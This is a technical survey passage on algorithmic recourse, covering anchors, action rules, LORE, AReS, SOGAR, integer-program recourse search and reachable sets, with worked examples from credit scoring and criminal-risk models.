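Suppose the invented lender now forgives a past default if the applicant earns at least 100,000 and has at most two open loans, and that 4% of past defaulters qualify. The rule "past default, therefore refusal" then has a precision of 96% and passes as an anchor. Its only condition can't be changed, yet A, who earns 50,000 and has one loan, could get approved by doubling that income. Precision is an average over other people's circumstances, but an applicant's recourse depends on the circumstances that applicant could reach, which may include the exceptions.

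A stricter threshold allows fewer exceptions but doesn't rule them out. If 300 sampled cases all get the same prediction, the true share of exceptions could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sampling also misses some possible cases, because it copies the remaining features from real rows and so never tries a combination of them that no past case had.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a more general version of this problem. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the original prediction alone left open. Anchors with a precision below 100% are uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can make an exception of any particular applicant while the rule keeps the same overall precision. Anchors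 become informative if their precision is perfect or if the reader knows that the tree is shallow. The theorem does not make a typical anchor worthless, since real lenders do not choose their models to defeat explanations. But the rule and its precision cannot by themselves support a firm conclusion about anyone else, or about the same person after a change. A lender could help by also disclosing how complex its model is.

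Anchors can also contradict one another. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that two anchors with different predictions might apply to the same case, but thought this unlikely because of the high precision threshold. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, reran the experiments on the income, re-arrest and lending data and found conflicting anchors in all of them. Conflicts were rarest for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and most common for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The two published lending rules also overlap as printed. An applicant with a score of 649 who wants $8,000 meets the conditions for both a bad loan and a good one, though rounding may explain this. When two anchors conflict, at least one gives the wrong prediction for that case.

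Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *MAnchors* that a single anchor explanation can take several hours to compute in some settings. Their software stores unfinished rules from earlier explanations, adapts them to new cases, and adds conditions until the precision is high enough. For the language model Llama 3 8B, this made the search 8.7 times as fast and cut the number of samples by 87%, while the rules stayed about as faithful to the model as before. More efficient sampling makes a higher precision threshold more practical, but any threshold below 100% still allows exceptions.

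### Finding everyone who has no recourse

Proving that a prediction is fixed requires searching through every action the person could take. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) does this for whole groups at once. It calls a region of possible profiles confined if everyone in it has a fixed prediction and responsive if everyone in it has recourse, though many regions are neither. Its method, ReVer, looks for the largest confined "box", a region with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. A box can be read as a rule, such as "male and aged 21 to 25".

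To show that a box is confined, the software has to prove that nobody in the box can reach a high enough score through a feasible change. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, the software can write these requirements as linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b. By Farkas' lemma, such a system has no solution exactly when there are weights y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy = −1. Multiplying the inequalities by these weights and adding them up would give 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so the weights are a certificate that nobody in the box can succeed.

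ReVer searches for the limits of the box and the weights at the same time, which makes the optimisation problem harder because it then contains products of unknowns. The lemma applies to continuous quantities, so whole-number features add another difficulty. Lawless and colleagues prove that under many common limits on change, such as "this can only increase", the software can treat these features as continuous without affecting the answer.

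They tested the method on logistic regression models for two credit datasets and one dataset of Twitter accounts, dividing each population into regions by its immutable features. For comparison, they also judged each region the ordinary way, by checking the people in the training data one at a time.

| Dataset | Regions | Certified responsive | Certified confined | Individual checks wrongly find recourse for all | Individual checks wrongly find recourse for none |
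|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc (credit) | 155 | 54.2% | 0.0% | 37.4% | 0.6% |
| givemecredit (credit) | 715 | 60.1% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.1% |
| twitterbot | 20 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |

On the heloc data, the individual checks found no fixed predictions in 92% of the regions, but only 54% actually had none. ReVer took less than five seconds per region on average. The errors in the table count possible people, many of whom may never apply. In a held-out set of real cases, only 1.9% of the heloc regions and 3.1% of the givemecredit regions contained someone with an overlooked fixed prediction. A lender that scores millions of applicants would encounter more such people.

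Lawless and colleagues also audited a scoring system that Pennsylvania publishes for use in criminal sentencing. It adds up points for 37 features, including age and gender, and classes an offender as low-risk if the total is below five. To isolate the effect of age and gender, the researchers held both fixed and let everything else vary, even criminal history, which nobody can change. ReVer found two confined regions defined by age and gender alone. One consists of men aged 21 to 25, who cannot be classed as low-risk no matter how minor their offence or how clean their record.

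That finding is a sufficient rule, and it is proved, whereas an anchor would be estimated. He cannot change the rule's conditions, so it gives him no advice, but a court or a legislature can use it to see precisely what the system does to young men. The researchers needed no data about any offender to obtain it.

The certificates depend on what the researchers assume people can change. For the heloc data, they treated an external estimate of the applicant's credit risk as fixed and did not link it to the debts that applicants could pay off. If paying off debts raises that estimate, some of the people they counted as having no recourse may have it. The method also works only for linear classifiers so far. It cannot handle the 400-tree models that produced the six published anchors, because the optimisation problem would become too large to solve.

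## Rules that state a change: bank customers and recidivism predictions

An anchor lists conditions that keep a prediction the same, and the applicant has to work out what would change it. Some methods state the change in the rule itself. In an early example from bank marketing, *Action-Rules*, Ras and Wieczorkowska (2000) wanted to show a bank how to make its customers more profitable. They called a customer's features stable if the bank cannot change them (e.g. age, marital status and number of children) and flexible if it can change or influence them (e.g. an interest rate or the approval of a home loan). An action rule states a change to flexible features and the move to another profit class that should result.

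### From two rules to one change

Their first example has eight customers, two stable features (a and c) and one flexible feature (b). The values are abstract, but b could be the type of account the bank offers.

| Customers | a (stable) | b (flexible) | c (stable) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x3 | 0 | S | 0 | Low |
| x2, x4 | 0 | R | 1 | Low |
| x5, x6 | 2 | P | 2 | Low |
| x7, x8 | 2 | S | 2 | High |

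The algorithm looks for the smallest sets of features that settle the profit class for everyone in the table, which here are {a, b} and {b, c}. It turns these sets into rules and drops any condition that a rule can do without. Two of the resulting rules are:

- if b = P, profit is low;
- if a = 2 and b = S, profit is high.

The outcomes and the values of b both differ. Combining the two gives the action rule "change b from P to S, and profit goes from low to high". It applies to x5 and x6, who have b = P. They also have a = 2, so after the change their values would match those of x7 and x8, who are highly profitable.

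The bank cannot do anything similar for the other four customers, x1 to x4. The table also yields the rule "if a = 0, profit is low", whose only condition is stable, and x1 and x3 already have b = S. Judging from these eight customers, x1 to x4 have what the previous sections called a fixed prediction, except that here it is the bank that cannot change it.

A second table shows how an action rule can promise too much. This time b and c are stable and a is flexible.

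| Customer | a (flexible) | b (stable) | c (stable) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Low |
| x2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Low |
| x3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | High |
| x4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Low |

From "if a = 1 and b = 1, profit is low" and "if a = 2 and c = 2, profit is high", the algorithm derives "change a from 1 to 2". The low-profit rule covers x1 and x4. After the change, x1 would have the same values as x3, but x4 would have a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1, a combination that no customer in the table has. Ras and Wieczorkowska conclude that the action rule certainly works for x1 and only possibly for x4. Even "possibly" may be too optimistic for x4, because both customers with c = 1 are unprofitable, including x2, who already has a = 2.

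The missing condition c = 2 is a problem. An action rule keeps a flexible feature only if it appears in both parent rules with different values. The formal definition requires the parents to have the same stable conditions, but the examples also include pairs in which only one parent has a given stable condition.

Flexible conditions can drop out too. Suppose someone applies the method to the invented lender, treating income and open loans as flexible. One parent rule is "income below 40,000, therefore refusal". The other is "income of at least 40,000, at most 2 open loans and no past default, therefore approval". Income is the only feature they share, so the action rule is "raise income to at least 40,000". Unlike an anchor, this rule contains a change, but it misleads the same two people, B and C. If they followed it, B would still have four loans and C would still have a past default,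 so the lender would refuse them both.

*SCARI* (Sikora, Matyszok and Wróbel, 2021) describes a later algorithm whose rules can avoid this. Some conditions restrict a rule to certain people, such as those with no past default. Others require a feature to end up in a given range whatever its current value, such as at most 2 open loans. With both kinds of condition, the lender's rule would be "for applicants with no past default, raise income to at least 40,000 and bring open loans to at most 2", which is correct for B and does not apply to C.

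Ras and Wieczorkowska also tried their algorithm on 20,000 records from a bank with more than 10 million customers. They found many pairs of rules that could form action rules. According to one such action rule, lowering a flexible feature code-named A75 from above 640.50 to 640.50 or less should move a customer from profit class 1 to class 3. The evidence is that customers with a low A75 tend to be in class 3. The researchers did not test whether lowering A75 for actual customers raised profits, and this pattern does not establish that lowering A75 would move a customer from one class to the other.

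### Who can change a flexible feature

"Flexible" in this work means that the bank can change it, which is nearly the opposite of what an applicant needs to know. The bank's column below follows Ras and Wieczorkowska's examples, and the customer's column applies the definitions used so far.

| Feature | Can the bank change it? | Can the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate on an account | Yes | No, except by negotiating or switching banks |
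| Approval of a home loan | Yes | No, only apply for one |
| Marital status | No | Yes, in principle |
| Date of birth | No | No |

The bank can act on "change b from P to S", but a customer who read it could not. The customer might not want the change either, since its aim is to raise the bank's profit. Ras and Wieczorkowska also suggest a use for customers whom a competitor might lure away. The bank can make them an offer that moves them to a less profitable class, which is better for the bank than losing them.

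The person who acts may also differ from the person whose feature changes. *Discovery of Interesting Action Rules*, by Raś, Tzacheva and Tsay, gives the example of a grocery store that stopped ordering kefir about a month ago and has lost some customers. Europeans who buy kefir are in the "excellent" profit class, and the remaining customers, also Europeans, are in the "average" class. The resulting action rule is that if Europeans buy kefir, they should move from average to excellent. Customers buy the kefir, but the manager makes this happen by stocking it again.

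Raś and colleagues then attach a cost to each change, supplied by experts, and look for the action rules with the lowest cost. A change has infinite cost if it is not feasible for even one of the customers it would apply to. This may suit a campaign that treats a whole group alike, but it would be much too strict for individual advice, because a single customer who could not make a change would rule it out for everybody else.

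Age caused difficulty here as well. *Discovering Semantic Inconsistencies to Improve Action Rules Mining* (Ras and Tzacheva, 2003) added a class of semi-stable features, which change over time in a predictable way. Ras and Tzacheva regarded stable features as highly undesirable, because the software can find more action rules when more features count as flexible. They therefore looked for databases that use a semi-stable feature in a non-standard sense, in which a business might control it. This is reasonable if the business does control the feature, but otherwise reclassifying it produces more rules without making anything easier to change.

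Even the right party may not know how to carry out an action rule. Sikora and colleagues point out that a recommendation to lower a patient's blood sugar from 95 to 80 does not identify a medicine. Researchers in this field call the missing step a meta-action, meaning an operation that causes the listed changes. In another example from Sikora and colleagues, a patient has a fever and pus on the tonsils. According to the action rule, if the temperature returns to normal and the pus disappears, the patient goes from ill to well. This describes recovery accurately, but a doctor could follow the rule by cooling the patient and wiping the tonsils, which would not cure the infection.

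Sometimes a person can change a feature without changing what it is supposed to measure. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate the abstracts of scientific articles for qualities such as novelty and replicability, then derived action rules for raising the grades that experts gave the articles. One rule is that if novelty goes from low to high and replicability from "no" to "yes", the grade should rise from average to best. An article's authors can act on this. But for an early version of their own abstract, the researchers suggested emphasising what was new about the work and pointing out that its use of an open model makes it easier to replicate. Better wording may well improve the language model's ratings, but it would not change the research, and experts who read the whole article might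 not change their grade.

### How LORE finds counterfactual rules

Action rules describe patterns in a table of past customers. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a method that explains a single prediction by a classifier. LORE produces a factual rule, which gives conditions that account for the prediction, much as an anchor does, and one or more counterfactual rules, which give conditions under which the prediction would be different.

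The original method did not consider what people can change. In one of its examples, a 22-year-old without a job or a car wants to borrow 10,000. One counterfactual rule requires an age above 25 and a loan of at most 5,000, and the other requires a job as a clerk and a car.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022), in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, present a successor, LOREsa, which lets the user limit changes to a feature in the same ways as the Julia package for counterfactual explanations: none, up only or down only. The software then works as follows:

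1. It generates cases similar to the person's. It starts with 500 copies of the person's own case, swaps values between copies, replaces some values with new ones, and keeps the 500 best results. It repeats this for 20 rounds.
2. It does this once for cases that get the same prediction as the person and once for cases that get a different one. This gives 1,000 neighbouring cases.
3. It fits a decision tree to the classifier's predictions for these cases.
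4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 until it has five trees, and merges them into one.
5. It reads the factual rule off the merged tree, by following the person's case from the root to a leaf and collecting the conditions on the way.
6. It collects all the paths that lead to a different prediction and discards those that break the user's limits. From the rest, it keeps the paths with the fewest conditions that the person does not yet meet. These are the counterfactual rules.

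"Best" in step 1 means the lowest score on one of two formulas. Let x be the person's case and z a generated case. Let d(x, z) be the distance between their features and l(x, z) the distance between the probabilities the classifier assigns to them. Both distances range from 0 to 1.

score for the same prediction = d(x, z) + l(x, z)

score for a different prediction = d(x, z) + 1 − l(x, z)

Both scores favour cases that resemble the person. The first also favours cases that get the same prediction as the person, while the second favours cases that get a different one. Exact copies of x get an infinite score, so none remain. The resulting cases cluster around the point where the prediction changes, where a tree needs the most detail.

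Step 4 is there because step 1 involves chance. The original LORE used a single tree, so the same person could get noticeably different explanations on two runs.

Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with a small decision tree for loan applications. The applicant is a 22-year-old man with an income of 800 and no car. The factual rule is that a man aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900 is refused. Four paths in the tree lead to approval.

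| Path to approval | Conditions he does not meet | Result if no feature is fixed | Result if sex is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 or under, male, income above 900 | Income | Kept | Kept |
| Aged over 17 and up to 25, female | Sex | Kept | Discarded |
| Aged over 25, income up to 1,500, owns a car | Age, car | Dropped: two changes | Dropped: two changes |
| Aged over 25, income above 1,500 | Age, income | Dropped: two changes | Dropped: two changes |

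With sex fixed, he receives one counterfactual rule, which requires him to raise his income above 900. Unlike an action rule, it includes the conditions he already meets. One of these is an age limit of 25, which he can find in the rule if he knows to look for it. The advice is sound today, but if he takes four years to reach an income of 950, he will be 26, and the tree will reject him unless he has also bought a car.

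As in the Finnish credit case, the discarded path is the one that would help him contest the refusal, because in this tree a woman of his age gets the loan whatever her income.

Assuming the merged tree reproduces the invented lender's rules exactly, LOREsa would do better than anchors or the early action rules. It would give B a rule that requires both a higher income and fewer loans. If the user marks past default as fixed, the software would discard C's only path to approval and correctly return no counterfactual rule.

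In general, though, an empty result does not prove that the prediction is fixed, because the tree only imitates the classifier near the person's case. The tree can also predict approval when the classifier refuses. When LOREsa turns a rule into a concrete example, such as the same man with an income just above 900, it therefore runs the classifier on the example and withholds the example if the prediction does not change.

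### The judge and the prisoner

The best-known illustration of LORE uses COMPAS, a dataset that the news organisation ProPublica collected on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A classifier predicts how likely each person is to reoffend. In the example, the factual rule for a high-risk prediction is "aged 39 or under, African-American, has reoffended before". The two counterfactual rules for low risk are "age over 40" and "race = Caucasian".

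Guidotti and colleagues point out that the race rule may be useful to a judge who wants to double-check the system's suggestion, but is of no use to the prisoner, who cannot change his race. They conclude that the usefulness of an explanation depends on who receives it, so the software lets the user set the limits on change. The list of fixed features can be empty for the judge but should include race for the prisoner.

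The judge does not need to change anything about the prisoner. If the race rule is correct, the classifier would have given a low-risk prediction to a white person with the same age and record, so the judge has good reason to give the prediction less weight or ignore it. The age rule is a weaker reason for doubt, because a judge might accept that age is relevant to reoffending. The prisoner can satisfy the age rule only by getting older. He cannot change his race or past offences, so neither the factual rule nor the counterfactual rules contain anything else he can change. His lawyer might still use the race rule to challenge the prediction.

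The bank's action rules also show that whether an explanation is actionable depends on who will act and what they can do, as well as on the features it mentions. For example, a bank can change an interest rate, a borrower can pay off a debt, and a judge can disregard a score.

A judge should check the race rule before relying on it, because it comes from the tree. When LOREsa generates neighbouring cases, it assumes that features are independent, and Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resulting cases may be unrealistic. The judge can test the rule by submitting the prisoner's own case to the classifier with only the race changed.

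The software enforces only the limits that users specify, and these are easy to get wrong. In a fuller example from the same paper, a neural network puts a 20-year-old African-American man in the highest of three risk classes. With no limits, the counterfactual rules involve a different age, sex or race, among other things. The researchers then fixed age, age group, race and sex. The remaining rules, which they present as actionable, require fewer prior arrests or more days between the man's screening and his arrest. He cannot change either, because both are in the past. Users can also specify that a feature may not decrease, and doing so for prior arrests would have removed the rule that requires fewer of them.

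### What the experiments measured

Guidotti and colleagues tested LOREsa on 13 datasets. Ten were tables, and the others contained images, texts and medical records. They trained random forests, support vector machines and two kinds of neural network as classifiers. For the tables, they trained on 70% of the cases and explained predictions for the other 30%.

On average, the merged tree agreed with the classifier on 99% of the neighbouring cases. The factual rules had 4.0 conditions, compared with 5.0 for anchors, and similar people got more similar explanations than with anchors or the original LORE. The factual rules covered more of the neighbouring cases than anchors did (74% compared with 28%) but were less precise (77% compared with 91%). The 77% figure is hard to reconcile with the tree's 99% agreement, and an appendix lists precision of at least 96% for each of three datasets, so it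 is unclear how much less precise the rules are. Generating an explanation took more than five minutes on average.

For actionability, the researchers counted the counterfactual rules and the changes each rule required, with and without limits. They report this for four datasets.

| Dataset | Features held fixed | Rules per person: without limits, with limits | Changes per rule: without limits, with limits |
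|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | Age, race, sex, native country, marital status | 2.9, 1.8 | 1.3, 2.2 |
| bank | Age | 1.4, 1.6 | 1.3, 1.5 |
| churn (customers who leave) | State and area | 2.0, 1.5 | 1.5, 2.3 |
| compas-m (reoffending) | Age, age group, race, sex | 3.5, 1.8 | 1.1, 1.3 |

With limits, the advice required more changes on average in all four datasets. On the income data, the average rose from 1.3 to 2.2, which suggests that many of the shortest routes to a better prediction involved changing features such as age or marital status. A competing method that produces altered cases instead of rules required 1.6 to 5.8 changes on the same datasets.

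These numbers measure how much is lost by imposing the limits, but not whether anybody could follow the advice. A rule counted as actionable if it changed nothing on the researchers' list of fixed features. The list for reoffending left out prior arrests, so a rule that required changing them could still count as actionable. No prisoners, borrowers or other users took part. The averages also do not show how many people received no rule at all, the most important thing to know about people who may have no recourse.

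### Recourse rules for whole groups

LORE explains one prediction at a time, so checking whether a classifier makes things harder for women than for men would require comparing thousands of explanations. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduces AReS, a method for writing a short set of rules for the whole population. Each rule has an outer condition that describes a group, such as "female", and an inner part that gives a change, such as "if unskilled, become skilled". Immutable features can therefore be useful in the outer condition, where they identify the people a change is for.

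AReS selects rules that work for as many refused people as possible, reach as many of them as possible, and require few, small and easy changes. In the experiments it could use at most 20 rules. To find out which changes are easy, Rawal and Lakkaraju propose asking experts to compare features in pairs. If β measures how hard a feature is to change, the probability that an expert judges feature i to be harder than feature j is

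p(i harder than j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

and the software works back from the experts' answers to the values of β. In their experiments, however, the researchers generated the comparisons at random, so the low costs they report for AReS say nothing about real effort.

The paper prints rules for a neural network trained on German credit data. One rule for men who are foreign workers has an unskilled applicant with at most a year in his job move to a skilled job and work there for at least four years. One rule for women has an unmarried applicant who does not own a house get married and buy one. Both changes are possible, but they are close to useless as advice to someone who needs a loan. An auditor, however, can see at once from these rules that the classifier requires different changes for different groups.

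AReS is better suited to that purpose, and the researchers tested it with 21 people. They built a model for bail decisions in which people who were not white had to change twice as many features as white people to get a favourable prediction. Of the participants who saw the AReS rules, 90% noticed that the model was biased, compared with 20% of those who saw averages of individual explanations. The comparison favoured AReS because the model was a set of rules in the AReS format. The software recovered these rules exactly, while the averages were misleading. With 36 more participants, the advantage was smaller for a neural network (89% to 44%) and disappeared for logistic regression, where 89% of both groups noticed the bias.

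Group rules are less reliable as advice to individuals. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods under the same conditions and found that only 17% of the changes AReS proposed on census income data led to the desired prediction. It also tested T-CREx, which uses decision trees to find rules for both individuals and groups (Bewley, 2024, *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*). The changes T-CREx proposed seldom led to the desired prediction, but those that did were small and realistic.

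*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) presents SOGAR, a more recent method that makes the trade-off between effort and success explicit. SOGAR divides the refused population with a small decision tree and assigns one action to each leaf, so everyone receives exactly one piece of advice. An action changes at most three features, and the user can rule out changes to others, such as sex, age and race. Its effort is the largest shift it requires in any feature, measured in percentiles, so moving from the 30th to the 50th percentile of income counts as 0.2. Its failure rate is the share of people who would follow it and still be refused. SOGAR does not choose one balance between effort and failure rate, but computes every tree of a given size for which neither can be reduced without raising the other.

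Chatzis and colleagues used SOGAR to audit a classifier trained on the census income data, which gave an unfavourable prediction to 87% of women and 55% of men. SOGAR found 4,142 such trees, and in 96.4% of them the sum of cost and failure rate was higher for women than for men. The trees all concern one classifier and one dataset, so they are not independent tests, but they show that the gap doesn't depend on one particular balance between cost and failure rate. The gap was narrowest among trees with very low or very high totals. Methods that produce a single summary tend to choose a low failure rate at a high cost, and an auditor who used one of them would probably have underestimated how much worse the women's options were.

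## Linear credit models and the search for a feasible change

When a program finds no actionable explanation for an applicant, either none exists or the search missed one. LOREsa cannot distinguish these cases. Ustun and colleagues, who defined recourse, also developed a search that can tell them apart for linear classifiers, which include the logistic regression models common in credit scoring.

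### Recourse as an optimisation problem

With features x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant w₀ that sets the threshold, a linear classifier approves an applicant if

w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ 0

An action a is a list of changes, one for each feature, that takes an applicant from profile x to profile x + a. The action set A(x) contains every action that is feasible from x. To find recourse, the software solves this problem:

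minimise cost(a; x)

subject to f(x + a) = approval, with a in A(x)

The cost represents the effort a change takes. It must be zero when nothing changes, and it must never be lower for a larger change than for a smaller one. The solution to the problem is the easiest change that gets the applicant approved, and if there is no solution, no feasible change will alter the prediction.

The action set also makes the earlier definitions exact. A feature is immutable if A(x) allows no change to it for every x, and conditionally immutable if A(x) allows a change for some x but not for others. A doctorate is conditionally immutable because a person can earn one but not lose it.

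The invented lender fits this scheme if each of its three conditions becomes a feature that equals 1 when the applicant meets the condition and 0 otherwise. Approval then requires a total of 3.

| Applicant | Income at least 40,000 | At most 2 open loans | No past default | Total now | Highest total within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

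The problem has a solution for B but not for A or C.

### Why an empty result is a proof

Real models allow far too many combinations of changes to test one by one. In one of the credit datasets that Ustun and colleagues used, eight features can change, and their possible values combine in about 49 quadrillion ways. The researchers therefore wrote the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

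For each actionable feature j, the user lists the possible changes aⱼ₁, aⱼ₂ and so on, with their costs cⱼ₁, cⱼ₂ and so on. The unknown vⱼₖ is 1 if the applicant makes the k-th change to feature j and 0 if not. The unknown uⱼ is 1 if the feature stays as it is. The program minimises Σ cⱼₖvⱼₖ, the total cost, subject to three constraints:

- Σ wⱼaⱼ ≥ −(w₀ + Σ wⱼxⱼ), so the changes add at least as many points as the applicant is short;
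- aⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖvⱼₖ, so the change to each feature is one from the list;
- uⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ = 1, so each feature either stays the same or changes in exactly one way.

Users can add further constraints, such as a limit on how many features in a group may change.

A solver splits the combinations of changes into branches and calculates the highest score that any combination in a branch could achieve. It discards a branch if that score is too low, or if the branch cannot contain an easier action than the best one found so far. If it discards every branch without finding an action, no feasible action exists. In the experiments, the search took less than a tenth of a second per person.

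When the features can change independently, proving whether recourse exists only requires moving every actionable feature to its most favourable limit and checking the score. For the same reason, restricting changes to fixed steps (say, income in steps of 5,000) doesn't affect whether the program finds recourse, as long as the options include the largest feasible change in each direction. It only makes the cost less exact.

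Most programs that generate counterfactual explanations do not search exhaustively, so a feasible change may exist even when they find none. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) ran one such program, DiCE, on people in the heloc credit data whom a model had refused. DiCE found no change for 42.7% of them and suggested trying other settings. About half of that 42.7% did have recourse, meaning a feasible change that would have reversed the refusal.

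### When a linear classifier leaves people without recourse

Ustun and colleagues prove three results about linear classifiers that approve some people and refuse others.

If every feature is actionable, everyone has recourse. A refused applicant can adopt all the feature values of any approved applicant, and the classifier must then give both the same prediction because their profiles are identical. The proof requires that people can change each feature to any value, so it fails if even one feature is conditionally immutable.

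If features have no upper or lower limits, a single actionable feature with a non-zero weight is enough to guarantee recourse under a linear model. Suppose an applicant is 10 points short of approval, and each extra 1,000 of income adds half a point. The applicant would need an extra 20,000 of income to reach the approval threshold. If a past default took away another 1,000 points, they would need 2 million more, but they would still formally have recourse.

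If features have limits, a single immutable feature can rule out recourse. Suppose three actionable features are worth one point each, a past default subtracts two points, and approval requires three. Someone with a past default can reach at most 3 − 2 = 1. If approval required only one point, the same person could be approved, so an immutable feature does not always rule out recourse.

Most features have natural limits, but someone has to choose the limits for others, such as income. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, so that nobody's prediction is classed as unchangeable because the limits were too tight. But a model may then appear to provide recourse when the required change is unrealistic, such as raising a person's income from $50,000 to $1 million. An auditor can spot such cases by measuring how difficult the required changes are.

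### Percentile costs and flipsets

For audits, the researchers use the same measure of cost as SOGAR, the largest percentile shift in any feature:

cost = maximum over j of |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

Qⱼ(v) is the share of people whose value for feature j is at most v. If the smallest value of this measure among an applicant's successful actions is 0.25, every successful action must shift some feature by at least 25 percentiles. The measure treats a percentile of income and a percentile of savings as equally hard to gain, unless an expert supplies different weights.

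For advice to individuals, the paper uses a second measure of difficulty, which gives a higher score to changes near the top of a feature's distribution. If a feature has to rise, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of people above the old value to the share above the new one. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would give improvements a negative score.) Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile scores log(10/5) = 0.69, more than six times as much as going from the 50th to the 55th.

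The software uses this second measure to build a flipset, a table of alternative changes, each of which is enough to get the person approved. After finding the cheapest action, it adds a constraint that rules out changing exactly the same combination of features, then solves the program again. It stops when it has enough options or none are left. This is the flipset for one person whom the researchers' most accurate model of credit card default refused:

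| Option | Most recent payment | Months with zero balance, out of the last six | Months with low spending, out of the last six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 → $790 | No change | No change |
| 2 | $0 → $515 | 1 → 2 | No change |
| 3 | No change | 1 → 4 | No change |
| 4 | $0 → $775 | No change | 6 → 5 |
| 5 | $0 → $500 | 1 → 2 | 6 → 5 |

Each option is actionable if the action set is right for this person. It gives the features to change, the amounts, and a guarantee that the change is sufficient. The guarantee assumes that everything outside the table stays the same, and a person who doesn't know what else the model uses may change another feature that affects the decision. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that must not change, or asking for slightly more than the minimum change. They also acknowledge that lenders may not want to give out flipsets, because people could pool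 them to reconstruct the model.

### Three experiments on credit data

The first experiment used records of 30,000 credit card customers. The researchers trained nine versions of a model that predicts default, varying only the penalty on large weights. Such penalties, called regularisation, are routine. The type used here sets many weights to exactly zero, so a higher penalty leaves fewer features in the model. With low penalties everyone had recourse, but with high ones some people had none because the model had dropped features they could have changed. For those who still had recourse, the median difficulty score of the required change rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The penalty made little difference to accuracy, so a developer who compared the models only on accuracy would have had no reason to notice these effects.

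In the second experiment, the researchers removed everyone under 35 from the training data to imitate lenders who have few records on young people. They compared the resulting model with one trained on everyone, and set both to approve 10% of applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.66 under the model trained without their age group and 0.14 under the other. The gap was smaller for other age groups. Each model's accuracy on its own kind of data did not reveal the disparity for young adults. On AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, the model trained without young adults scored 0.710 and the other 0.693.

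The exact costs should be treated with some caution, because the action set allowed the number of late payments to go up or down. One option for a 28-year-old was to have one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, since the model gave such payments a positive weight. Another was to reduce the number of payments 30 to 59 days late from one to zero, although nobody can undo a late payment. But both models had the same action set, so these flaws do not explain the whole difference between 0.66 and 0.14.

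The third experiment tested whether a model that does not use an applicant's sex can still make recourse harder for one sex. The researchers trained such a model on data from 1,000 German loan applicants, then compared women and men with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk. They found that the difficulty of recourse can differ between the sexes. They give the flipsets of one matched pair, a woman and a man who were both good customers. Each could get approved by taking a smaller, shorter loan and having a telephone. The woman had asked for $7,432 over 36 months and would have had to reduce her request to $912 over 7 months. The man had asked for $15,857 over 36 months and would have had to reduce his to $3,684 over 21 months.

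Each dollar off the loan improved both applicants' scores equally, but he had asked for more than twice as much as she had, so he could reduce his request by more. The pair shows that people with equal predicted risk can have very unequal options, though one example cannot establish how common such gaps are.

### Reachable sets for other classifiers

The integer program relies on the classifier being simple enough to write as a constraint. Kothari and colleagues avoid this by separating the person's options from the classifier. Their software first lists every reachable profile. Together these make up the reachable set:

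R(x) = {x + a : a in A(x)}

It then runs the classifier on each profile and reports recourse, a fixed prediction or, if the list is incomplete and every profile on it is refused, no verdict. This works for any classifier, and developers can reuse the same lists for any number of models.

The paper illustrates this with 150 borrowers and two features, both of which can change only from "no" to "yes".

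| Has applied before | Aged 60 or over | Repaid | Did not repay | Most accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Refuse |

The 42 people in the last row cannot reach any other row, so all of them have a fixed prediction, including the 15 who repaid. Approving everyone would remove the problem but raise the number of wrong predictions from 48 to 60.

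To list the possible actions, the software repeatedly solves an integer program for the smallest one it has not yet found, until none remain. It saves time by dividing the features into groups that do not affect one another and listing the options for each group separately. A theorem can sometimes show that an applicant has recourse without running the classifier. Suppose a quarter of the people in a dataset who repaid have profiles that the applicant can reach. A classifier that refused all of those profiles would wrongly refuse at least a quarter of the people who repaid. If the classifier wrongly refuses a smaller share than that, it must approve at least one of the profiles, so the applicant has recourse.

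Kothari and colleagues applied the method to three credit datasets, using only constraints that hold for everybody. This is the share of refused people with a fixed prediction under each type of model:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost (trees built in sequence) | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| german | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| givemecredit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

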